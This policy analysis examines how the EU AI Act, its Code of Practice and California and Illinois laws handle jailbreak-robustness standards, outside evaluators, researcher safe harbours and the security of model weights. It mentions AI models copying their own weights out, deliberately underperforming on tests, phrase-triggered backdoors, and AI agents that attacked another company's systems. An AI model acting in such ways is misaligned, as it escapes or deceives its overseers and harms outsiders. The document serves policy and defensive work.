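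The main argument for a common minimum standard is that, as Timm and colleagues point out, an attacker refused by one model can try another. If four models could help equally well with a weapon, excellent safeguards on three of them would do little to protect the public while the fourth remained easy to jailbreak. Companies cannot solve this problem by each deciding what risk is acceptable, because those with the strongest safeguards cannot make a competitor improve.

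FAR.AI proposes its own minimum standard, which a model meets if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that passes may still be insecure, but the results support the claim that a model's failure shows that its developer has neglected defences that other companies have publicly described and already use, such as independent filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals.

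One objection to numerical floors is that developers can game them. Maple and colleagues note that developers can tune their models to both public test prompts and public judges, which raises scores without making the models more robust. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for this reason. FAR.AI likewise avoided copying public jailbreaks word for word, because developers often block the exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

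The test is harder to game if the regulator draws fresh attacks each time. A developer that could memorise 50 prompts can't separately block 100 million combinations, so to pass reliably it would have to make the model resist the underlying techniques, which is what the regulator wants. The developer might still neglect techniques that are missing from the library, so even if its model passes, it should always have to undergo open-ended testing by specialists as well.

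A fixed threshold would also become outdated. Suppose a law required that finding a universal jailbreak cost at least $250. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have passed, because finding one cost $278. If the price of using the model then fell by 80%, the same search would cost about $56 and the model would fail with the same safeguards. A floor expressed as a success rate avoids this problem, but its meaning changes with the library of techniques, because new techniques make the test harder and old ones become easier to block.

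To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 random attacks is universal, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a success, by the rule of three. An automated judge can grade that many attempts, but when successes are so rare, its errors could determine the result. A regulator would therefore need people to check every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures.

A developer could also pass a jailbreak test by making its model refuse too many legitimate requests. Anthropic says that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. If a hospital's security team cannot get help repairing its own software, the public is not obviously safer. Any minimum standard for robustness should therefore include a test of whether the model helps with legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

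Models with public weights are the hardest to set a floor for. A floor that covered only prompts would be too easy for them, since anyone can remove the refusals afterwards. A floor that included fine-tuning might be impossible for any model with dangerous skills to meet. But if regulators exempted these models, attackers could use them instead of hosted ones. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has public weights, to draft harmful requests for their tests. Strict rules for hosted models will achieve less as the best downloadable models become more capable.

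These problems are reasons not to write a percentage into the AI Act, but the AI Office could use its guidance to set a minimum standard for hosted models whose release depends on safeguards. The standard could at first cover only severe risks and known techniques. The Office could run the test alongside reference evaluations of capability, with the same secrecy and regular renewal, and give no legal presumption to a company that passes. A company that failed would have to explain why its safeguards were still sufficient, for example because the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. A developer whose safeguards allowed 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts would need a strong explanation. The existing wording of Measure 5.1 allows such a test.

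Within California's disclosure system, the Legislature could take the simpler step of requiring each large frontier developer to publish how many attacks it tried, how it chose them, how much skill and time the attackers had, and how many universal jailbreaks they found. It would no longer be enough for a developer to say it had tested its safeguards extensively, and readers could tell whether the safeguards had withstood a thousand random attacks or a month of attempts by experts.

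## Bringing in outside evaluators and protecting independent researchers

Even if Cedar tests its model's hacking skills and safeguards carefully, it is a company that wants to release the model. Signatories of the Code therefore promise to appoint outside evaluators before release and to give selected outside evaluators free access afterwards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used third parties, but does not require them to use any. Uninvited researchers can also find serious flaws, but they risk being sued or losing their accounts.

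### Evaluation before release

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the signatory's own team, to test a model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, and proper information security. If they will see trade secrets, they must also agree to protect them.

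The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, time and resources, by the same standard that applies to its own team. The Code's rules against insider theft remain in force, so Cedar could have the evaluators work on Cedar's machines instead of giving them a copy of the weights.

The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. If Cedar could read an outside team's hacking tasks, it could train its next model on them or block those exact requests, and the team could never reuse the tasks.

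Cedar must describe the evaluators' access and resources in its Model Report, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office. The direct route is better because evaluators who had only three days, for example, can say so without Cedar editing their account. Cedar must also include any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

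The outside evaluators cannot veto the company's decision. Suppose Cedar's next model solves 44% of the hacking tasks in the company's own evaluation and 53% in the outside one. Cedar's danger tier starts at 50%, so the two results would lead to different decisions. Cedar still makes the decision, but it has to tell the AI Office whether and how the higher figure influenced it.

### Two ways to release without outside evaluators

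A signatory can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, the new model must meet three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur;
- the model scores no higher on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
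- no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

Suppose Cedar develops a smaller, cheaper version of its model that solves 35% of the hacking tasks, compared with 52% for the original. If it also meets the other conditions, Cedar can release it without a new outside evaluation for cyber offence. But if customers can connect the smaller model, but not the original, to laboratory equipment, Cedar may still need outside evaluators for biological weapons.

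The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also be the reference model, even if no outside evaluator ever assessed it. In either case, the signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The allowance for older models will matter less over time, because new flagship models will usually score higher than anything from early 2025.

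A company might try to use each exempt model as the reference for the next one, so that many minor gains add up to a large one. The Code seems to rule this out, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment and an exempt model has skipped part of it.

The exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models. But the signatory itself runs the benchmarks that determine whether outsiders will test the model. A lightweight benchmark can also miss a new ability that a month of open-ended testing would have found. The AI Office should therefore be most sceptical when a company claims the exemption for a model it advertises as a major improvement.

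If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. During that time, the newer model can apparently stay on the market without an outside evaluation, unless another rule requires its withdrawal.

The other exception applies when a signatory looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Cedar could widen its safety margin from 10 to 15 percentage points, so that a score of 45% would already count as reaching the tier.

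A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose evaluators and negotiate contracts. A company that opens its call three weeks before launch has not really searched early. A search can also fail because the company offered too little money or access, so the AI Office should ask who applied and what terms the company offered.

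### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after a model reaches the market. The signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to its most capable released version for the risk in question and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get access to the written reasoning of both versions, where available. The signatory can provide access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. Models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from this requirement.

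Signatories must publish suitable criteria for judging applications. The number of evaluators, the criteria and the security measures may differ between versions of a model. For example, Cedar might admit 40 teams to the released version but only five to the version without refusals, because a leak from one of those five would be much more dangerous.

The signatory may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on the test inputs or outputs without express permission. It also promises not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an evaluator's account would be technical retaliation. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

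- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and minimise, keep private and delete any such data they come across;
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that put the public at serious risk;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat;
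- follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the signatory may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A longer delay is reasonable if an evaluator finds a universal jailbreak for weapons requests that Cedar cannot repair in six weeks, but not if the finding is merely embarrassing.

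This protection covers only evaluators the signatory has selected. A student who finds the same jailbreak through an ordinary subscription has no protection under Measure 3.5, and neither does an applicant Cedar turned down. The Code encourages wider participation by listing bug bounties, community evaluations and support for independent research as examples of monitoring, but signatories only have to take these examples into account. Researchers who study models from companies that have not signed, such as Meta, cannot rely on the Code.

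Even a selected evaluator may find the promise hard to enforce. The signatory makes it under a voluntary code, so an evaluator who loses an account would probably have to complain to the AI Office. Evaluators can protect themselves better by having the five conditions and the publication deadline written into their access agreements.

### California's new laws on verification and auditors

SB 53 does not discourage early access for outsiders. Its definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives a third party primarily to evaluate or develop a model. Cedar can therefore give evaluators access months before launch without first publishing a transparency report.

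On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on "AI auditors", which may be individuals, companies or other organisations, and "covered AI audits". A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI model or system to comply with state law.

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) says the state has to certify organisations by January 2028,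 but the enacted text sets that deadline only for the preparatory work.

Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit before they release a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. But if a large developer commits in its SB 53 framework to using such an organisation, it must honour that commitment, as it must any other.

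An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek verification. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model had a certificate would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over injury or property damage. The claimant would have had to prove that the developer was careless. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for verification and less to gain from a lenient verifier, because a certificate would not give them that presumption.

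The mandatory part of AB 1405 binds auditors, not developers. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must disclose their methods and the standards they apply, and keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and a violation can lead to removal from the registry.

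| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Develop criteria for designating verification organisations (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | By 1 January 2028 |
| Seek designation or hire a designated organisation (SB 813) | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Open the registry of auditors (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency | By 1 January 2029 |
| Register before offering, selling or conducting a covered audit (AB 1405) | AI auditors | From 1 January 2029 |

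It is unclear how much model testing will count as a covered audit. A firm that checks, on Cedar's behalf, whether Cedar's staff followed the SB 53 framework would almost certainly be conducting one. A team that only measures whether a model can design a pathogen probably would not have to register, because it is testing the model's abilities, not Cedar's internal controls. Safeguard testing falls between the two. If Cedar promises in its framework to maintain a particular filter, it arguably needs that filter to comply with state law, so a team that tests the filter for Cedar may be conducting an audit. The agency can adopt regulations under AB 1405 and should settle this before 2029. Otherwise, small research groups may stop testing to avoid the paperwork.

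Illinois goes further than California by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they qualify as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines the developer's compliance and internal controls, but no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026).

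### Testing without an invitation

Anyone who repeated FAR.AI's comparison of leading models through an ordinary account would send each model hundreds of requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Usage policies generally forbid such requests, whatever the reason. The model's developer can close the account and, in some circumstances, may be able to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) identifies two federal laws that developers could use against researchers in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. A paying customer is authorized to use the model, so whether a jailbreak exceeds that authorization is debatable. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who circumvent technical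 measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safeguards are such measures.

Both risks have precedents. Companies have used the first law against security researchers, and the second hampered their work enough that they asked for an exemption. OpenAI tried to have the New York Times' copyright case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

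Account suspensions are the more immediate problem. As of early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they compared.

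These threats also affect what researchers study and publish. Longpre and colleagues report that some avoid studying the most dangerous attacks, delay disclosure or share findings only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. A jailbreak in a less studied model could therefore go unreported for longer.

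The researchers, who want companies to change their policies, based this account on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, not a survey. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who avoided safety research altogether because of the risks, so it could understate the problem. Companies may have changed their terms since early 2024, so researchers should check the current terms before they start.

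### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In 2024, many companies already offered one for traditional security research, such as finding a way into another customer's account, but it usually did not cover research on jailbreaks or harmful answers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after it saw an early draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a safe harbour much less reliable for anyone whose findings might embarrass the company.

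Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make a legal and a technical commitment to independent researchers. Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who comply with its disclosure policy, would treat their access as authorized, and would waive conflicting terms of service. Under the technical commitment, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, offer independent review of applications for access, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect privacy, avoid harming users or systems, and usually keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period of about 90 days.

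Measure 3.5 of the Code adopts much of this, including the ban on both legal and technical retaliation. It normally limits publication delays to 30 business days, less than half the usual 90 days. But the Code protects only evaluators the company has approved, while the proposed safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the rules. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with professional auditors and offer uninvited researchers no protection from lawsuits or suspensions.

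Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to make a weapon, or who sold the jailbreak instead of reporting it, would have broken the rules and could not claim the protection. The current terms also deter honest researchers more than criminals, who have little reason to respect a usage policy.

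This reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. A court can take a year to establish what someone intended, but a company that sees 50 requests about nerve agents in one evening has to decide at once, because the user may get the instructions before the company has proof of bad intent. A technical safe harbour can still allow immediate suspension. Cedar could suspend the account, have someone independent review the case within a few days, and restore access if the research was genuine. An honest researcher would lose a few days of work, which is tolerable in the most dangerous domains.

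Vetting researchers in advance would reduce such interruptions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, non-profits or government bodies approve researchers, who would then use traceable access keys. The approving body would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's platforms. However, companies could choose only friendly partners, and people without an institution, such as the artist who tested Midjourney, might find no one to approve them. Advance vetting should therefore be an additional route for sensitive work, not a condition for protection from lawsuits.

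A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images even for a test. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy defines that research in terms of security flaws and vulnerabilities, so it may not cover a researcher who gets a model to produce hate speech. Legislators or prosecutors would have to protect researchers from criminal charges, for example through a statute or a broader policy.

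### The access evaluators need

In 2024, the most common complaint about access was that outsiders could see only a model's final answers. Longpre and colleagues explain that researchers often need the model's raw numerical outputs, the version before safety training, and continued access to a version that does not change. Without these, a tester whose request fails may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. If the developer updates the model during the test, the tester cannot tell whether a jailbreak stopped working because of the update or had only worked by chance.

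The Code addresses much of this complaint for evaluators whom a signatory appoints, because adequate access can include raw outputs, internal calculations and a version of the model with few safeguards. It does not expressly require signatories to provide a version that stays unchanged, so evaluators should ask for one in their contracts.

Public accounts of outside testing do not always show whether evaluators had the time and access they needed. For example, Anthropic's account of the attacks on Claude Fable 5's safeguards gives the testers' hours only as a combined total. It does not show how long each organisation had or whether any of them could examine the model's internal calculations.

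Cost can be as great an obstacle to outside evaluation as secrecy. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to The Next Web, the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. Few university groups could have paid for such an investigation themselves.

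### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR's inquiry also shows how an evaluator can come to depend on the company it examines. OpenAI provided the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A model may overlook or excuse behaviour it shares with a related model. Investigators can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the material and repeating part of the analysis with another company's model.

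Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give selected evaluators free access, because otherwise only wealthy organisations could test the models. Free credits become a problem when the company can decide case by case who gets them, how many they get and whether they will get more. An evaluator that needs another $400,000 in credits next year has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

California's new laws address the most obvious conflicts of interest. SB 813 requires the state agency that sets criteria for verification organisations to consider whether they manage such conflicts and remain independent of the companies they assess. The organisations may accept payment at market rates, but it may not depend on the result. Under AB 1405, registered auditors may not review their own work, and the people conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during it.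 An auditor also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of that company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job there for a year after the audit, but the Legislature dropped that restriction, so they can seek one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead.

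Even with a fixed fee and no pressure from the developer, an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of more work. Suppose an evaluator charges Cedar $300,000 per model, whatever the result, and Cedar releases four models a year. The evaluator could lose $1.2 million in annual income if a harsh report leads Cedar to hire someone else.

A developer can bias the results by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent teams would find that Cedar's model solves 44%, 47%, 50%, 52% and 55% of the hacking tasks. The average is just under 50%, and three of the five results reach Cedar's line for the danger tier. If Cedar knows from experience which team tends to report low scores, it can hire that team and release the model with an outside report that shows 44%, and no rule on fees or later employment would prevent this.

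Developers have legitimate reasons to take part in choosing evaluators. An evaluator may handle a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and a careless one could leak it. Developers also know which technical skills the work requires, and it is fairer for them to pay for the tests than for taxpayers. But these reasons justify only a right to reject evaluators with poor security or the wrong skills.

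It would be better for a public body to approve a pool of evaluators and assign them to models, by lot where several are suitable, while developers pay into a common fund. Cedar could object to an assignment on stated grounds, but it could not pick the most lenient team or threaten to withhold the next contract. SB 813 could supply the pool, since the state will have criteria for judging competence, but under the current law developers would still choose from it.

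Until such a system exists, developers should at least publish how they chose each evaluator, what they paid, how long the evaluator had and which versions of the model it could use. AB 1405 requires auditors to list in their report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. But they deliver the report to the company they audited, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

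## Securing model weights and the places where models are tested

Cedar's safeguards do not limit a stolen copy of its model, however well they performed in tests. Using such a copy costs far less than training a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens for under $5,000. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may reveal it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

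### The European duty and the Security Goal

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but Recital 115 suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through security policies, technical solutions and controls on digital and physical access.

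Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific. Each signatory must set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security has to withstand, taking into account what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The goal must cover at least two groups:

- **Non-state external attackers.** The Code describes these as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
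- **Insiders.** These include disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have taken a job at the company. The Code also includes accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage, which is called self-exfiltration.

The signatory must add any other attackers it expects. It must protect the model throughout its lifecycle, until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. If Cedar withdraws a model from sale but keeps an archived copy, it must still protect that copy. The signatory may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable.

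### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists security objectives and pairs each with at least one measure:

- **Company networks.** Signatories must use multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, email filters against phishing and regular software updates, and must keep any guest network separate.
- **Stored weights.** They must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the copies with at least 256-bit security, and set up alerts in case anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
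- **Weights in use.** They must restrict physical access to data centres and, where appropriate, use confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the rest of the machine during processing.
- **Interfaces.** They must authorise each person and program that can reach the weights, check these permissions at least every six months, and review the software for flaws.
- **Insiders.** They must run background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access to the weights, train staff to recognise and report threats, check training data for tampering, and put sandboxes (isolated computing environments) around models to prevent self-exfiltration.

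The register is useful because developers have not always kept weights in one place. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

Appendix 4 also suggests limiting how fast data can leave an interface. Suppose Cedar's model has 400 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, so the weights fill 800 gigabytes. The time a thief needs to copy them is

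time = size of the weights ÷ output rate

At one megabyte per second, the copy would take about nine days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than two and a half years, which gives Cedar's security team ample time to notice. But ten kilobytes per second is only about 1,700 English words per second, which might be enough for a small research team but is far too little for a public service with 10,000 people reading answers at once. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Based on these figures, they seem to suit internal interfaces much better than public ones.

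A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. The report must also describe the Security Goal, the measures, how they meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

### Attacking the company instead of the model

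Under Appendix 4.5, signatories must check that their security works. They commit to frequently red-teaming their networks and premises, rewarding outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, and periodically testing the integrity of staff. They must also install tools that detect intrusions, give outsiders a secure way to report problems, and have a team ready to respond.

Suppose Cedar hires a security firm to steal a dummy file as large as its real weights. One tester sends a researcher a fake login page, and another tries to enter the data centre dressed as an air-conditioning engineer. In a separate integrity test, an actor offers an employee money for a password, and Cedar checks whether the employee reports the offer.

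The security firm's testers may never prompt Cedar's model. They start without access and succeed if they get the weights file out, whereas red-teamers normally have permission to use the model and succeed if it does something harmful. A good result in one kind of test is therefore no evidence of a good result in the other. The two do overlap in places, since RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that make a system run an attacker's code. A team testing a model that has access to tools should therefore also check whether its prompts can reach the company's servers.

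The Code has weaker requirements for outside security reviews than for outside model evaluations. It requires an independent security review only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company is the first to judge. If Cedar commissions a review, it must include any available report in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. If Cedar decides its own team has enough expertise, the AI Office may have only that team's account of its security.

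### The exemption for models that public ones have overtaken

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, so spending heavily to protect it would do little for public safety. The glossary specifies that the comparison is between single versions of models.

Alder, the invented company with duties only in the EU, keeps its weights private. The table compares two versions of its model with the best public model at the time on invented scores from hacking and biology tests.

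| Month | Alder's version | Hacking / biology | Best public model | Must Alder protect this version under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A1 | 40% / 45% | 30% / 35% | Yes |
| June | A1 | 40% / 45% | 48% / 50% | No |
| September | A2 | 55% / 52% | 48% / 50% | Yes |
| November | A2 | 55% / 52% | 60% / 46% | Unclear |

In June another company publishes a better model, and A1 becomes exempt. In September Alder fine-tunes A1 into A2, which is better than any public model, so the commitment applies to A2 but still not to A1. Alder would be unwise to dismantle its security between June and September. If it keeps both models on the same servers, protecting A1 carelessly could help an intruder reach A2.

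The Code doesn't define "inferior" for a model that is worse at hacking and better at biology, as A2 is in November. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of limiting systemic risk. A2 should therefore stay protected, because a thief who wanted help with a pathogen would still gain something that no public model offers.

Test scores are also uncertain, and a model may deliberately underperform. Signatories that use the Code's separate exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models must add a safety margin to the comparison. Commitment 6 does not require one, but a cautious company would add it anyway.

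The exemption can also leave a gap in protection during training. A new model starts out less capable than the public ones but may overtake them halfway through a run, and its developer will learn of this only at the next evaluation. From the first day of training, Alder should protect any model it expects to overtake the public ones.

Article 55 has no equivalent to the Code's exemption, so a signatory that relies on the exemption must still provide "adequate" protection under the Act. However, the AI Office would have little reason to demand much for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

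### One item in California's list

California law requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework (seventh item) its cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This wording covers insiders as well as outside hackers. It also covers tampering, since someone who secretly altered Cedar's weights could make the model misbehave only when it received a certain phrase. The word "unreleased" most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, so it should include the weights of a model that customers use through Cedar's website. If it meant only models that nobody outside the company can use yet, the item wouldn't cover the most widely used models.

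The rest is up to the developer, because the statute doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, set minimum measures, or require anyone to test whether the practices work. Cedar would probably address the item by writing that it encrypts its weights and restricts access to authorised staff. Writing that no more than 30 people can access the weights would bind it to that limit, so it has a reason to leave the number out.

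A developer that redacts details of its security must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a full description of Cedar's defences would help a thief. But it makes a company's security much harder for the public to judge than its model tests, and the law does not provide for routine inspections by officials. Birch, the invented frontier developer with revenue of only $100 million, does not have to publish anything about its security, although its weights could be as dangerous as Cedar's.

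### How the Code's attacker compares with RAND's levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. The attackers' resources in the table come from the *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of AI development.

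| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, with up to $10,000 and several weeks | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, with about ten professionals, up to $1 million and several months | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, with about 100 people, up to $10 million and a year | Four |
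| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Eight |

The Code's non-state attacker is almost identical to the one at SL3. The measures in Appendix 4 match that level less well. Some of them, such as confidential computing and integrity tests of staff, appear in RAND's benchmarks only at SL4. But RAND requires external reviews from SL2 upwards, and SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, an elite outside red team with access to designs and code, and secure suppliers. Appendix 4 doesn't mention suppliers. A signatory that only followed the appendix could therefore fail to stop the attackers it must name in its Security Goal. Measure 6.2 also requires it to meet the goal, so the AI Office can ask for more. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

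The Code also does not specify how likely the defences must be to work. Suppose Cedar's defences would stop any one group of this kind 95% of the time. If ten groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A company with an especially valuable model should therefore aim well above the minimum.

### Whether companies should have to withstand states

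The Code doesn't explicitly require defence against foreign governments. A signatory must include "other expected threat actors" but could argue that it expects none. That argument would be hard to believe for the most capable models, since a model that can find unknown flaws in critical systems is an obvious target for an intelligence service.

RAND's evidence supports a stricter rule. Intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Known cases understate the danger, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead, because a state can reuse tools it has already paid for. A company whose Security Goal covers only criminals and insiders could meet that goal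 and still lose its model to state attackers, who are best able to exploit it.

The main objection is that companies may be unable to comply. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Strict protection would also slow research. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Such limits would also make it harder to give outside evaluators the deep access they need.

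*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest of RAND's five security levels into a standard for data centres. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to the techniques that developers use to build better models. They consider the first three levels practical today, but expect the fourth and fifth to reshape how companies work and possibly to require government help.

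Their report also shows the limits of protecting weights alone. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of techniques could train an equivalent model with about one-eighth of the computing power. Spies can learn techniques from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, without accessing the weights. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, but Appendix 4 concentrates on weights, and SB 53's item on security mentions only weights.

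Requiring companies to reach SL5 immediately would be a mistake, because nobody knows how to do it. But the AI Office could reasonably expect the developers of the most capable models to include state attackers in their Security Goals, work towards SL4, and give dates for the slowest changes, such as rebuilding data centres. Governments that want protection at SL5 will probably have to help provide it.

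### Isolating the tests

Developers often test models for hacking skills after removing the models' safeguards, so the test environment needs particularly strong isolation. The Code's most specific rule on this covers sandboxes and gives virtual machines and the isolation of running code as examples. Signatories must also take appropriate security measures when they give evaluators deeper access to a model.

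The sandbox rule is narrower than it looks, because its stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out. A model can attack someone else's computers over the internet without copying its weights out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Other parts of the Code cover that danger less directly. Signatories may continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and those risks include loss of control and cyber offence. The AI Office could therefore object to a badly isolated hacking test even if the weights were never at risk.

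The exemption for weaker models covers all of Commitment 6, including the rule on sandboxes. This makes sense for protections against theft but not for protections against attacks on outsiders, since a model weaker than the best public one may still be able to break into a poorly defended hospital. The Commission should separate the two kinds of protection when it next revises the Code.

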